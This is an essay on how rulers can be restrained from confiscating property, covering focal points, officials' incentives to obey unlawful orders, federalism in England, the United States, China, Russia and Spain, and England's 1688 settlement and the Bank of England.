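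Between battles, Myerson's ruler can govern without his captains, because his subjects use his decisions to coordinate. Suppose two peasants want to claim the same ripe field, but both lose if they fight. If the recognised ruler awards it to one of them, the other expects him to claim it and gives way, even with no soldier present. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for an outcome that people choose because they expect one another to choose it, and in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* Myerson bases political institutions in general on this idea. On this account, the ruler's authority has the same foundation as a constitution that limits him, and either can disappear if people stop expecting one another to respect it.

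### Officials who may not carry out the order

Rulers seldom confiscate property themselves; they rely on subordinates to do it. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, examined what happens when subordinates worry that they might later be punished for carrying out a ruler's orders. They wrote mainly about torture, killings and attacks on peaceful protesters, but their reasoning applies to any order that carries this risk, which could include an order to confiscate property.

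In their model, the ruler chooses a policy and many officials then decide how hard to work at it. Carrying out a lawful order brings no later risk. If the order is unlawful and the ruler eventually loses power, officials may be prosecuted or lose their jobs, and those who worked hardest at it face the heaviest penalties. But the harder they all work, the longer the ruler is likely to last. An official therefore works hard at an unlawful order if he expects his colleagues to, because he then thinks the ruler will survive. If he expects them to do little, he thinks the ruler may fall and does little himself.

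In Dragu and Polborn's numerical example, officials put an effort of 2 into a lawful order. Under the same law and penalties, their effort on an unlawful order can settle at either 1.876 or 0.592. An official's chance of having to answer for what he did is about 3 per cent at the higher level and about 84 per cent at the lower, and in each case he correctly expects this.

The ruler compares what he would gain by breaking the law with the effort he would lose from officials. In the example, he loses one unit for every unit of distance between the law and his preferred policy, and gains one for every unit of effort. If he expects officials to be zealous, he obeys the law only when it is within 0.124 of his preferred policy. If he expects them to hold back effort, he obeys a law as far away as 1.408. More than nine tenths of that restraint comes from what officials expect of one another. Dragu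 and Polborn chose the numbers to show that this can happen, so the example is little evidence of how often it does. Some risk of punishment is also necessary, because without it officials would have no reason to hold back.

A well-known law can help to set those expectations. If every soldier knows that the law forbids firing on peaceful crowds, and knows that the other soldiers know it, then an order to fire tells each of them that the rest may hesitate. The constitution did the same for the clothiers and the landowners, but here it can work without any public protest. Dragu and Polborn regard this as an advantage over Weingast's account, in which citizens have to resist together. (An enforcer that needed no officials, as an AI system might not, would escape this restraint.)

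An official can never be sure that he will escape being held to account. After Greece's military government fell in 1974, the new government prosecuted soldiers and policemen within two years. In Argentina and Chile, courts began convicting hundreds of officials more than 20 years after the dictatorships ended. Officials may also doubt that they will keep their rewards. Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech (2018), in *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law*, argue that officials have a reason to disobey if they expect a later, law-abiding government not to enforce the present government's unlawful acts. For example, an officer whom the king pays with a confiscated house might have to give it back.

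During the Arab uprisings of 2011, rulers lost power in Tunisia and Egypt, where soldiers did not use force against the crowds, and held on for longer in Bahrain and Syria, where soldiers did. Dragu and Polborn cite these cases as illustrations. The cases fit the model, but the soldiers may have differed in other ways, such as how closely they identified with the regime.

Dragu and Polborn tend to favour punishing junior officials even when the leaders who gave the orders go free, because officials who expect an amnesty are more willing to carry out the next unlawful order. They recognise that this may seem unfair to people who were following orders. The prospect of such punishment would still deter a ruler who expected to escape trial himself, since he would have to find officials willing to risk it for him.

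### How rulers keep people from acting together

A ruler can also influence what people expect of one another, and he can pay some of them not to join a challenge to him. Acemoglu (2022), in *Political Economy Lectures 11 and 12*, uses a game between a kleptocratic ruler and two groups of producers to study how disastrous leaders stay in power through divide and rule. The prospect of a bribe may be enough to protect the ruler. If the clothiers know that the king would outbid them for the landowners' support, they do not try to remove him, and he does not have to pay the bribe.

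The landowners cannot enforce the king's promise to share the plunder any more than his promise not to rob them. Once he has ruined the clothiers, the landowners are the only people left to rob. A strong court could reassure them, because a king who cheated them would then lose his throne. But the same court would also make them the king's reliable partners in robbing everyone else.

Supporters may also prefer to keep their number small. Myerson considered captains who share the revenue equally, so that each newcomer reduces everyone's portion. In his example they choose a group of 18, while a single leader would recruit 30. The smaller group is weaker against outside enemies. The people best placed to restrain a ruler therefore have a reason not to extend their protection to others.

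Tyrants such as Ivan the Terrible and Stalin abused even their own courtiers. Myerson says they did it by spreading so much suspicion that nobody could coordinate against them. He regards such cases as exceptional, because nobody who foresaw how these men would rule would have helped them to power. After Stalin's death, he adds, the Soviet party elite gained secure privileges, which is closer to what his model predicts. This explains why a known tyrant would have trouble recruiting supporters, but it is little help to people who have already helped a ruler to power without foreseeing his tyranny. In Stalin's case, the consequences lasted for decades.

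Dragu and Polborn expect a ruler to look for ways around his officials. He can keep unlawful policies secret, or appoint relatives and members of his own ethnic group, who would suffer anyway if he fell. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, for example, kept the regular army weak and his private forces strong, and gave family members key posts. Officials who already face the maximum punishment have no reason to avoid committing another crime. Dragu and Polborn therefore suggest it may be better to punish mainly the crimes committed near the end of a regime, though they acknowledge that such a rule would be hard to design.

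A ruler can also make the publicly known limits on his power unclear. Nineteenth-century constitutions in Latin America let the executive take "the necessary measures" against internal threats, and governments often used these clauses against peaceful dissent. An official who receives an order under such a clause cannot easily tell whether his colleagues will think it unlawful.

Even when the legal limit is clear, the ruler may be able to go slightly past it. In one version of Dragu and Polborn's example, the law allows policies up to 1.8 and the ruler would like 3. Officials work almost as hard as usual for anything up to 2, but much less hard beyond that. He chooses 2, which is worth 0.876 to him, compared with 0.8 for obeying the law and 0.592 for taking everything he wants. He is limited by the point at which officials expect one another to balk, which may be close to the legal limit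 without matching it.

The best answer to these objections is that suppression also depends on people willing to carry it out. A king can forbid meetings, but he needs officers to break them up, and he cannot fill a whole government with relatives. Written rules can also make people harder to win over. According to *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots* (2024), a constitution makes a powerful leader's promises credible when it gives legislators their own reasons to oppose him, which discourages him from both bribing and coercing them.

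These answers show that restraint is possible, but not when to expect it. If the same laws can support both obedience and plunder, either outcome is consistent with the theory. Dragu and Polborn note that a country with heavier penalties for officials may have more violations than one with lighter penalties if its officials expect one another to comply with the ruler's orders. This makes it hard to measure the effect of punishment by comparing countries.

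Ertürk (2019), in *Elite Collective Agency and the State*, points out that elites have to deter the state from abusing its power while relying on it to discipline defectors among themselves. If the landowners agree to stand by the clothiers and one landowner takes the king's bribe, the others may want a court to punish him, but the king's court may be the only one strong enough to do it.

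## Dividing the state's power, and dividing it too far

People who resist a ruler from inside one state have to guess whether others will join them. Under Weingast's own remedy, many local governments would each run the economy in their own territory, so a clothier whose town treats her badly could take her business to another town, whatever the other clothiers do.

### Weingast's five conditions

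Weingast called this arrangement *market-preserving federalism*. Mercatus Center's *State and local federalist relationship must be market preserving* traces two of its conditions to the political scientist William Riker and the rest to Weingast. Weingast, Qian and Montinola (1994), in *Federalism, Chinese Style*, list five:

1. The country has a hierarchy of governments, such as a national government above provinces.
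2. Each government has a defined area of authority and is autonomous within it.
3. The national government cannot change that division at its own discretion.
4. Local governments have primary responsibility for the economy, and goods, workers and capital can move freely between their territories.
5. Every government faces a *hard budget constraint*, meaning that nobody rescues it if it spends more than it can raise.

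A country that meets only conditions 1 and 2 is a federation, but its national government may be able to take back the powers it has handed out and interfere in the economy as before. Condition 3 prevents this. Condition 4 keeps the national government out of most economic decisions and leaves it to police the common market and supply things such as a sound currency. The condition also stops provinces from trapping firms inside their borders. A province that could do so would have the same power to confiscate from those firms as a national government.

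Under Condition 5, local officials suffer when they ruin their own taxpayers, because they cannot count on a bailout. At the national level, the condition stops a government from printing money to get around the limits on its authority. *Federalism as a Commitment to Preserving Market Incentives* (Qian and Weingast, 1997) describes two temptations a state has to resist: taking the gains of firms that succeed and rescuing firms that fail.

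But somebody has to enforce conditions 3 and 5. *Bailouts, budget constraints, and leviathans* (2003) objects that research on federations had not explained how hard budget constraints arise or become self-enforcing. A national government strong enough to discipline the provinces is probably also too strong for them to check. This is the fundamental political dilemma again, with provinces in place of subjects. Weingast hoped that provinces that had grown rich under the arrangement would defend it.

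### How leaving restrains a local government

The clothier makes 60 a year before tax and pays 30 of it. Suppose the next town also charges 30, and moving there would cost her 12, once. If her own town permanently raises its annual tax to 31, and her discount factor is 0.95, the increase has a present value of 20. That is more than the cost of moving, so she moves. A single king with no neighbours could have charged her nearly all 60, because her only alternative was to make no cloth.

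Seizure is harder to prevent. The clothier cannot move her cloth out of a warehouse in time, and if the town takes it she loses 160. But she will spend next year's 100 somewhere else, and so will any other clothier who thinks she might be next. The town therefore loses their future taxes, as a king would. The clothiers give up much less than they would under a king, because they can go on earning 30 a year in the next town, whereas they would have to stop working to punish him. This makes their threat to leave easier to believe, and nobody has to organise it.

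Burdensome rules can also hurt a town even if no firms leave. Weingast and colleagues point out that such rules raise the costs of the town's own producers, who then lose customers to producers elsewhere. Towns that want to attract capital and workers have a reason to offer secure rights, roads and utilities.

All this protects some property much better than other property. A merchant can move her money and a weaver can move himself, but a landowner can't carry off his fields, and a mill is worth little away from its river. Once the mill is standing, the town can take a good deal from its owner before he abandons it. What exit protects best is the investment that nobody has made yet. (Owners choosing among rival AI enforcers would be in a similar position, provided they could take their assets with them.)

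Exit also restrains taxes that most people want. Cai and Treisman's *Does Competition for Capital Discipline Governments?* describes scholarship that considers this discipline harmful, because governments afraid of losing capital cut welfare services and environmental rules that citizens value. In Hatfield and Padró i Miquel's *A Political Economy Theory of Partial Decentralization*, the typical voter owns little capital and would like to tax it to pay for public goods. If investors expect this tax, there will be little capital to tax. Voters can commit themselves to lower taxes by handing spending to competing local governments, but they choose to hand over only part of it.

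How much the threat of capital flight helps may depend on how well a country is governed. Blouin, Ghosal and Mukand find in *Globalization of capital flows and the (in)disciplining of nations* that the threat can improve matters in a country whose government is failing. A government that already manages well tries to limit its exposure, since capital can also flee for reasons unrelated to the government's conduct.

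### England, the United States and China

Weingast argued that federalism was central to the growth of England in the eighteenth century, of the United States in the nineteenth and early twentieth, and of China after its reforms began in 1979. England had no federal constitution, but he saw that there, as in China, growing businesses increased local governments' resources. Local officials therefore had a stake in those businesses' success, which is Olson's encompassing interest on the scale of a county.

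American states kept inventing barriers to one another's goods, and Weingast and colleagues think the common market would not have survived without constant policing by the Supreme Court. So competition among the states depended on a national body with the authority to overrule them. That competition also did nothing for enslaved people in the South, who could not leave, and the autonomy of the southern states protected their owners.

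China was the surprising case because it had no independent courts, developed law of property or democracy, yet its economy had grown by about 9 per cent a year for fifteen years. Weingast and colleagues looked for an explanation in relations between Beijing and the lower governments. By 1985 the central government controlled firms producing only 20 per cent of the output of state-owned industry at or above township level, while provinces and cities controlled firms producing 45 per cent. Under contracts that began in 1980, a province typically agreed to send Beijing a set amount or share of its revenue for several years and kept the rest.

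The best evidence that the budget constraint mattered comes from firms owned by townships and villages. These governments could neither print money nor put up trade barriers. In 1989, during a national squeeze on credit and investment, about three million of their firms went bankrupt or were taken over by other township and village firms, while the state rescued almost all of its own loss-making enterprises. Even so, by the end of 1992 township and village firms produced between a quarter and a third of China's industrial output.

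Weingast's evidence for condition 3 comes from the same squeeze, when Li Peng, the conservative premier, tried to take investment and financial powers back from the provinces. Weingast reports that the governor of Guangdong, one of the fastest-growing provinces, refused, many other governors followed him, and the attempt failed. Such resistance would be expected if the limit were self-enforcing. But he and his co-authors also acknowledged that many local governments kept out one another's goods, and that nobody had written the decentralisation into lasting institutions.

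### Who could dismiss the governors

The gap in condition 3 soon became clear. The revenue contracts ended in 1993, and in 1994 Beijing replaced them with a national tax-sharing system that gave it a much larger share of revenue. The provinces bargained over the terms but did not stop the change. China kept growing fast for many years afterwards, which is hard for the theory to explain. Either the remaining limits on Beijing were enough to reassure investors, or investors had been relying on something else.

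Blanchard and Shleifer (2000), in *Federalism with and without Political Centralization*, thought it was something else. They compared China with Russia, where local governments had more political independence and mostly obstructed new firms, either to protect old ones or because too many officials were demanding bribes. In their model a local government can foster growth or kill it. Growth brings extra revenue *y*, of which the local government keeps a share *a*. Killing growth brings it a private benefit *b*. If fostering growth makes it *p* times as likely to stay in office, it chooses growth when

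*p* × *a* × *y* > *b*.

Suppose growth would bring in 100 and blocking it is worth 30 to the governor. Studies that Blanchard and Shleifer cite put *a*, the governor's share of the gains from growth, at about 0.8 for Chinese provinces and about 0.1 for Russian local governments. At 0.8, the governor gets 80 from growth and needs no other incentive to foster it. At 0.1, he gets 10, so he will foster growth only if doing so makes him more than three times as likely to keep his post. The two figures describe different levels of government, and Blanchard and Shleifer call the comparison preliminary.

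Blanchard and Shleifer put more weight on *p*, a governor's chance of staying in office after supporting growth divided by the chance after blocking it. The Chinese Communist Party could appoint and dismiss governors, and it promoted those whose regions did well. Russia's governors had to win elections in which Moscow had little influence, and old firms might help the candidate who protected them, so *p* may have been below 1. If so, no realistic share of revenue would have been enough to make governors support growth. Blanchard and Shleifer concluded that the benefits Weingast attributed to federalism depended on a strong political centre. They were following Riker, who had argued in 1964 that a federation cannot last without one.

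Their account assumes that the central government wants growth, or at least wants it more than local governments do. They defend this assumption for the transition from planning, arguing that one failing factory can capture a town more easily than a whole country. But the arrangement offers little general protection for property, because a party that can dismiss a governor for obstructing private firms can also dismiss him for protecting them. Guangdong's defiance suggests that Beijing could not have dismissed many successful governors at once without harming itself, so its power had some limits. Still, the Chinese record is better evidence that the leadership had reasons not to confiscate property than that it was unable to.

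Competition between regions can also weaken the national government. Cai and Treisman (2004), in *State corroding federalism*, observe that both supporters and critics of local competition assume a national government that can collect taxes and enforce rules. Competition may erode that ability if, for example, a region can attract firms by helping them avoid national taxes.

In a later piece on *Federalism, Chinese Style*, Liu and Weingast describe another kind of delegation. They suggest that Beijing has in effect left much of the work of settling disputes and preventing fraud to private online marketplaces, which are developing their own legal systems. A seller can then have a contract enforced without an effective public court. But this doesn't guarantee that her property is safe from Beijing, because a government that leaves a job to a private company can usually take the job back.

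### When the ruler is too weak

Weingast's conditions mostly concern what a government must be unable to do. In *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States*, Acemoglu (2005) asked what happens when a government can do too little. Many political scientists blamed poor growth in Africa on states that could not tax or regulate, and South Korea had industrialised under General Park with few formal checks on his power. In the 1990s, governments in richer countries and in countries with more constrained executives also tended to collect a larger share of national income. If limits on government worked simply by keeping taxes down, one would expect the opposite.

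In his model, citizens first decide how much to invest. The ruler then sets a tax rate and decides how much to spend on next year's public goods, such as roads and courts. Citizens can then hide output from the tax collector, but they lose a share δ of whatever they hide. They would hide their output rather than pay a rate above δ, and the ruler has no reason to charge less once they have invested. The tax rate is therefore δ, which also measures the state's strength, from 0, where the ruler can collect nothing, to 1, where he can take everything.

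A citizen who invests *e* when public goods stand at *A* produces

*y* = *A*^α *e*^(1−α) / (1 − α),

where α, between 0 and 1, says how much public goods matter compared with private investment. Citizens invest less as the tax rises. The ruler cares only about the revenue that a road will bring him, so he builds nothing if he can't tax the traffic. He also builds nothing if the tax is so high that there will be no traffic. A further number, φ, is above 1 and says how quickly extra spending on public goods runs into diminishing returns.

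With α = 1/2 and φ = 2, output after the first year is proportional to δ(1 − δ)². The δ appears because a ruler who can collect more builds more. One of the two (1 − δ) factors comes from citizens, who invest less when the ruler collects more, and the other from the ruler, who builds less because he foresees this. The table shows the results, with the best outcome in each column set to 100.

| Highest tax the ruler can collect | Output | Citizens' net income | Ruler's gain |
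|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 55 | 69 | 13 |
| 25% | 95 | 100 | 56 |
| 33⅓% | 100 | 94 | 79 |
| 50% | 84 | 59 | 100 |
| 90% | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Output is highest when the state's strength is one third. Citizens would like a somewhat weaker state and the ruler a stronger one, but neither wants an extreme. A ruler who can take up to 90 per cent gets about an eighth of what he would get if he could take at most 50 per cent. He would gladly accept that limit, but a mere promise to keep to it would be no more believable than the promise to the clothier.

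In general, output is highest when the state's strength is α/(φ(1 − α) + α). If public goods matter more, with α at 2/3 and φ still at 2, the best strength rises from a third to a half. Acemoglu suggests this may explain why political scientists, who tend to think the state's contribution is important, worry more about weak states than economists do.

The table's warning should apply less strongly to Weingast's federalism, because easy exit should do less damage to public goods than easy evasion. A town whose firms can leave at no cost does resemble a ruler with δ at 0, but a farmer who moves away gives up the road, whereas one who hides his grain keeps using it without paying. A town with good roads and honest courts can therefore charge something for them even when its taxpayers are free to go.

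Acemoglu then lets citizens replace the ruler at a cost. A ruler taxes too much if he is very hard to remove. If he is very easy to remove, he keeps taxes low but builds little, because he may lose power before he benefits. This runs counter to the simple lesson of Myerson's strong court, where a leader could win support only because he could be removed.

Acemoglu describes a way out, which he calls a *consensually strong state*. Citizens can easily remove the ruler, but they tolerate high taxes as long as he spends enough on public goods. If he doesn't, they replace him. In such a state, making the ruler easier to remove increases public investment instead of reducing it. Both sides have to be patient, and citizens have to trust that they can replace him. Acemoglu thinks this describes most rich democracies, where taxes are high and governments are under fairly close control. The model shows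 that such a state can exist. High taxes in constrained states are consistent with the model, but rich countries may simply find it easier both to collect taxes and to constrain their governments.

### Spain's constrained kings

North and Weingast treated Spain as a country that suffered from unchecked royal power. Irigoin and Grafe (2012), in *Bounded Leviathan*, argue instead that growth suffered because Spain's kings had too little power over their own territories. They imagine a curve that plots a state's net revenue against the effort it puts into coercion. The curve rises and then falls, even if tax rates never change. When there are few tax collectors, hiring more brings in more money, but past some point an additional collector costs more than he collects, and people start to resist.

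North and Weingast's England before 1688 would be on the falling side, where less coercion could bring more revenue. Irigoin and Grafe put Spain on the rising side, mostly on eighteenth-century evidence. Spain then collected about as much per head as France, and Britain two or three times as much as either. Yet Spain seems to have used much less force than France. When people distrusted one of its supposedly forced loans, some refused to pay and the king did nothing. The French crown enforced its tobacco monopoly fiercely, while the Spanish crown negotiated with each territory, tolerated a good deal of smuggling, and still earned about twice as large a share of its revenue from tobacco as France did.

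Lenders do not seem to have been afraid either. Royal bonds held by the cathedral chapter of Zamora returned 7.4 to 8.6 per cent in the later seventeenth century, but only a little over 4 per cent by the middle and later eighteenth. When Spain borrowed in Amsterdam late in that century, it paid 3.5 to 5 per cent, comparable to what Britain paid. Debt service took about 7 per cent of the government's spending in peninsular Spain over the century, compared with a third to a half in Britain and France.

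These figures are less decisive than they look, because one cathedral's accounts are a small sample and a king who hardly borrows is a safer risk than one who borrows heavily, whatever his constitution. The Crown's record looks worse in the seventeenth century, which is closer to the period North and Weingast were writing about. As Irigoin and Grafe themselves mention, the Crown then imposed taxes and surcharges on some of its older bonds. This was a form of confiscation, since it cut what the bondholders received. From 1798 the Crown also forced religious institutions to sell property and take government bonds in return. The evidence still establishes that a king without an English-style Parliament could be heavily constrained, and that people lent to him on good terms for much of the eighteenth century.

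The constraint came largely from the towns, which controlled most of the taxes, as they had when Philip II's bankers wanted security for their loans. But each town had its own tax rules, which determined such things as the size of a wine barrel or the length of a piece of silk, so nobody could standardise the measures without disturbing the taxes. Credit was also local. Convents and cathedral chapters lent cheaply to people they knew, but money could be plentiful in one town and scarce in another, and specialised banks were slow to develop.

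Spain therefore had something like Weingast's condition 3, a centre that could not easily override local governments, without the common market of condition 4. He and his co-authors predicted that such a country would be full of local trade barriers, as Spain was. On this reading, Irigoin and Grafe's evidence weakens the claim that predation was the main obstacle to growth everywhere in early modern Europe, but supports Weingast's view that decentralisation alone is not enough.

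### How much power, or who directs it

The danger a state poses to property seems to depend on who decides how its power is used and whose agreement they need first, not just on how much power it has. A tax office that can find every workshop in the country threatens the workshops if one man directs it, but much less if he needs the consent of workshop owners. If the amount of power alone determined the danger, Britons in the eighteenth century should have had more to fear than Spaniards, since their government took far more from them, and Acemoglu's consensually strong state would be impossible.

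The amount of power a state has still matters, because control can change hands. Whoever captures an efficient tax office can take more than someone who captures a bad one, and owners will have had less practice at hiding their property. A weak state limits how much can go wrong, but it also provides fewer roads and courts and may leave people's goods unprotected from their neighbours.

Sharing control also does not protect people who have no part in it. When Spain expelled the Jesuits in 1767, the Crown took their property and, in the Americas, left local administrators to sell it. The power to confiscate was shared there about as widely as in Irigoin and Grafe's account, and well-to-do local investors made large profits from it.

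## North and Weingast's account of England after 1688

Britons in the eighteenth century paid much more tax than Spaniards, and they lent their government sums that no earlier English king could have raised. North and Weingast thought people lent so much because the Crown could no longer change the terms of its promises on its own.

North and Weingast covered the years before 1688 only as far as their argument required. They started from the problems that the Whigs, the winning side, had with the Stuart kings, and asked how the new institutions solved them. In a footnote they admitted that their account contains strong elements of "Whig" history, which presents the English past as progress towards parliamentary liberty. They also said little about religion, though they recognised that religious conflict directly caused many of the events they described.

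### A king running out of land to sell

People expected an early Stuart king to "live on his own", paying for government from his own income as he would for a large household. Parliament voted taxes mainly for wars and other unusual needs. When James I took the throne in 1603, Crown lands supplied about half the yearly revenue. But Elizabeth I had already sold a quarter of the lands for £750,000, James sold another quarter, and Charles I sold the rest. Each sale covered a shortfall but made the next one larger. By 1617 the lands brought in only £80,000 of a total revenue of £450,000, and the Crown was spending £486,000.

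James and Charles looked for money that Parliament did not control. They imposed new customs duties, which almost balanced the budget in the 1630s. When a landowner's heir was still a child, the Crown managed the estate and often kept its full value. It sold exemptions from laws, sometimes after reviving a rule that nobody had enforced for years. It also sold peerages, and by the outbreak of the Civil War it had doubled the number of lay peers in the House of Lords. This hurt the existing peers, because each of their votes counted for less and the newcomers were likely to side with the king.

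The Crown did not keep to the agreed terms of any of its four forced loans between 1604 and 1625. In July 1616 it still owed £112,000 of the £116,381 it had borrowed in 1611–12. When the 1617 loan fell due after a year, James paid the 10 per cent interest but did not repay the principal, and he made the lenders renew the loan. For several years after that he paid no interest and forced them to renew it each year.

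In 1624 the Crown cut the rate on this loan to 8 per cent without the lenders' consent. (North and Weingast attribute the cut to Charles, who did not become king until 1625.) It repaid the principal in 1628. If it never made up the missed interest, the payments on £100 lent in 1617 were worth only about £44 at the time of the loan, discounted at the promised rate of 10 per cent. The Crown borrowed another £60,000 in 1625 and did not repay that until 1628 either.

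By the 1630s the Crown could not borrow from London or abroad. The historian Robert Ashton, whose figures North and Weingast used, thought the Crown's treatment of lenders helped explain why London's moneyed men later supported Parliament against the king.

### Courts the king could overrule

English law already prohibited some of these practices. The common law courts had ruled against the Crown's use of monopolies, and in 1624 Parliament passed a statute against selling monopolies over existing trades, but the Crown found ways around both.

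The king could create new rules by proclamation, and special royal courts would enforce them. One of these, the Star Chamber, combined legislative, executive and judicial powers. It had the final say on the king's special powers and could sometimes reverse judgments against him. The king also paid the ordinary judges and could dismiss them whenever he liked. James dismissed Chief Justice Coke and Charles dismissed Chief Justice Crew for ruling against the Crown, and the judges who remained mostly supported it. A soap-maker who lost his trade to a royal monopolist might therefore lose his case even if the law supported him.

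Parliament tried to use its control of taxes as leverage. It gave the king lists of grievances, such as his creation of monopolies, and offered him money if he would address them. The king often refused, dissolved Parliament and looked for money elsewhere. North and Weingast acknowledge that Parliament made the problem worse by withholding funds, because a poorer king had more reason to confiscate.

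*Crown revenue and the political culture of early Stuart England*, a thesis on the same deadlock, puts more of the responsibility on the king's subjects. They preferred undermining the regime to confronting it, so they kept the Crown short of money and blocked financial reforms, often by calling them arbitrary government. Charles eventually pushed through reforms that let him rule without Parliament, but he lost the consensus his government depended on, and the government collapsed in 1640.

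### The silver in the Tower

Sources disagree about the amount and year of the most notorious Stuart confiscation, the seizure of merchants' bullion in the Tower of London. North and Weingast followed the historian Christopher Hill, who gave £130,000 and 1640. Hodgson (2016), in *1688 and all that*, gives £200,000 and 1638. The Venetian ambassador in London, Giovanni Giustinian, reported the decision as that week's news in a dispatch of 27 July 1640 (British History Online, *Venice*, 1924), so Hill's year is correct. This makes Hill's amount safer too, though Giustinian gave no total.

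Giustinian described something closer to a forced loan than an outright seizure. The king would take a third of the silver brought to the mint for coining, about £43,000 if the total was £130,000. He would pay 8 per cent a year, pledge the customs as security, and promise to repay within six months. Giustinian added that people did not believe the king. Much of the silver belonged to Genoese merchants in Madrid, and those affected warned that Spain would stop sending silver to London once the news arrived. The king's ministers also planned to mint £500,000 in coins that were three parts copper to one part silver, at the same face value as silver coins. This would have been another form of confiscation, since anyone who had to accept the coins would have received less silver than he was owed.

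The diarist Samuel Pepys, in *Friday 17 August 1666*, recorded a different version he had heard in conversation, in which Charles seized the money but the merchants got it released within a few days. This is hard to reconcile with the numerous bankruptcies in Hill's account. Perhaps the king first took all the silver and then kept a third as a loan, though neither Giustinian nor Pepys wrote that.

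Pepys's companion also told him that merchants would never forget the seizure, and that this was one reason a bank was unsafe under a monarch. The seizure of 1640 was still causing distrust of the Crown 26 years later, under Charles's son. Selgin (2012), in *Those dishonest goldsmiths*, suggests that people may even have confused the Crown's embezzlement of stored coin with the conduct of London's goldsmiths. The goldsmiths have a reputation, which he thinks is undeserved, for secretly lending out coin that customers had left with them for safekeeping.

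### What Parliament changed

Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, required the common law courts to try all property cases, and dismantled the administration through which the king had regulated trade. But after the monarchy returned in 1660, the Stuart kings found other ways to get money and power. Charles II defaulted on more than a million pounds of debt in 1672, and the Crown later rewrote borough charters to shut out its opponents. James II tried to control the local officials who oversaw elections, according to Works in Progress' *The secret cause of the industrial revolution*. In June 1688 seven aristocrats invited William of Orange to invade.

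North and Weingast concluded from these events that a lasting settlement had to repair the king's finances as well as limit his powers. If it only took away the particular powers a king had abused, he would look for others when he was short of money.

In their account, the settlement made Parliament a permanent part of government, and the king could no longer call or dismiss it entirely as he pleased. Only Parliament could authorise new taxes. It also limited the Crown's independent income, so the king needed its cooperation to pay for his policies. It soon gained the right to audit how the government had spent its money, which it had never had before. The king's power to make rules by proclamation became much narrower and subject to the common law. Judges could now lose their posts only if they were convicted of a crime or both houses of Parliament voted to remove them. (Hodgson and several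 historians he cites dispute how much of this was new.)

The Stuarts had punished opponents by jailing them without charge and demanding excessive bail. North and Weingast regarded political liberties as part of the protection of property, because an owner has little security if the king can jail him for objecting to a seizure.

The central change was that the Crown needed Parliament's consent to alter the terms of a loan or a tax. The government could still act in a crisis, because Parliament could agree to change the terms of a loan if a war made it necessary. Parliament represented wealthy people, so they could expect it to refuse changes that would hurt them.

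### Taxes tied to loans, and the Bank of England

England went to war with France in 1689 and had to borrow more than it ever had before. Parliament began to set aside a new tax for each long-term loan in the statute that authorised the loan. For example, the government borrowed £723,394 at 14 per cent under an act of January 1693. An additional excise, a tax on goods produced at home, was to cover the interest of about £101,000 a year. Since the tax revenue was already committed, the king had less discretion over whether to pay the lenders each year. The towns of Castile had protected Philip II's bondholders in a similar way.

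Under this system, lenders could still lose money if the tax set aside to repay them raised too little, as happened with several loans. In 1698 the government created a separate fund to cover such shortfalls.

By 1694 the government had spent its first large long-term loan and needed another. It sought £1.2 million at 8 per cent and invited the subscribers to form a corporation, the Bank of England. The money came in faster than many had expected. Subscribers put up a third on the first day and another third over the next two days, and the loan was fully subscribed ten days later.

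The Bank managed the government's loan accounts and made sure payments to lenders continued. It could not lend the Crown money, or buy Crown land, without Parliament's explicit consent. The government's loans now went through this single institution, which would have had to stop its own payments if it stopped receiving interest, as the historian Thomas Macaulay later pointed out. A king who defaulted on an old loan would therefore have had trouble using the money from a new one.

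Philip II's Genoese bankers had relied on their private dealings with one another to act together. The Bank of England gave English lenders a formal organisation, so if the king defaulted on one of them, it could affect his dealings with all of them.

Hodgson attributes the Bank's founding to the needs of the war, which he says the Revolution caused by changing England's alliances. This explains why the government wanted so much money in 1694, but North and Weingast were trying to explain why people were willing to lend it.

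### Why the king would keep to the settlement

North and Weingast gave two reasons why the settlement was self-enforcing. First, a king who broke it risked removal on grounds set out in the Declaration of Rights, which Parliament presented to William and Mary. Second, a king who kept to it received enough taxes to govern and to fight wars. The new arrangement let William fight the major war he wanted against France. North and Weingast argued that he was so satisfied with the arrangement that its division of powers became precedent.

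A king with a better income has more to lose by seizing property, which is also why a heavier tax could make the clothier's cloth safer. Parliament's veto helps by reducing the amount he can seize. The impatient ruler who preferred seizing cloth worth 160 to collecting future taxes worth 150 would keep his promise if he could seize only half the cloth, worth 80, without Parliament's consent.

The settlement also changed how kings paid for wars. Earlier kings had usually paid for large, unexpected wars by making sudden demands on wealthy subjects. William could borrow the money and spread the cost over many years of taxation. North and Weingast wrote that the new methods of finance virtually eliminated such demands, which they expected a king would otherwise make in wartime despite his concern for his reputation.

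Parliament's control of funding may have restrained the king more reliably than the threat of removal. It had taken a civil war to remove Charles I and a Dutch army to remove James II, and a later king might have doubted that his subjects could do it again. Funding gave him a reason to cooperate even if nobody was ready to rebel, provided he wanted something Parliament would pay for.

### Why Parliament would not behave as the Crown had

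If Parliament was now more powerful than the Crown, it might have started confiscating property itself. North and Weingast did not think its motives were any better than the Crown's, but they argued that confiscation had become harder for anyone to carry out.

Under the Stuarts, a merchant who wanted a monopoly had to persuade the king. After 1688 he needed the approval of the Crown and both houses of Parliament, and courts that none of them controlled could still strike the monopoly down. North and Weingast cited the economists Robert Ekelund and Robert Tollison, who had argued that favours are harder to obtain from a legislature because its members disagree with one another. Power over public spending was also divided. Only the Crown could propose an expense, and only Parliament could grant the money, which it could do only for the purpose the Crown had proposed.

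How much the three vetoes protect property depends on how far the interests of the king, the Commons and the Lords differ. Suppose each would approve half of all proposed seizures. If they decide independently, only one proposal in eight will pass. If they always want the same things, half will pass, just as with a single veto.

North and Weingast also thought that Parliament lacked the means to confiscate property. The central administration that had enforced the Stuarts' economic controls was gone, and many groups would have opposed even a small replacement because it might grow. However, Hodgson finds clear evidence that state administration and taxation grew immediately after 1689. The new tax officials did not do the work of the old royal regulators, but a state that can collect heavy taxes has much of what it needs to confiscate property.

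The Whigs who came to dominate Parliament had their own reasons for restraint. They did not want officials interfering in the affairs of the merchants and other businessmen who supported them. They also preferred to leave the common law courts alone, so widespread regulation of markets would have led to a clash with the courts. But this restraint depended partly on who held the majority in Parliament.

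The argument is also weaker for lenders than for landowners. A landowner who held no government debt might have gained if Parliament had stopped paying interest and cut his taxes. He would have had a reason to keep paying if he expected the country to need to borrow again in the next war, but the landowners' veto alone would not have protected lenders. North and Weingast claimed only that more groups could now defend themselves, which still left out people without representatives.

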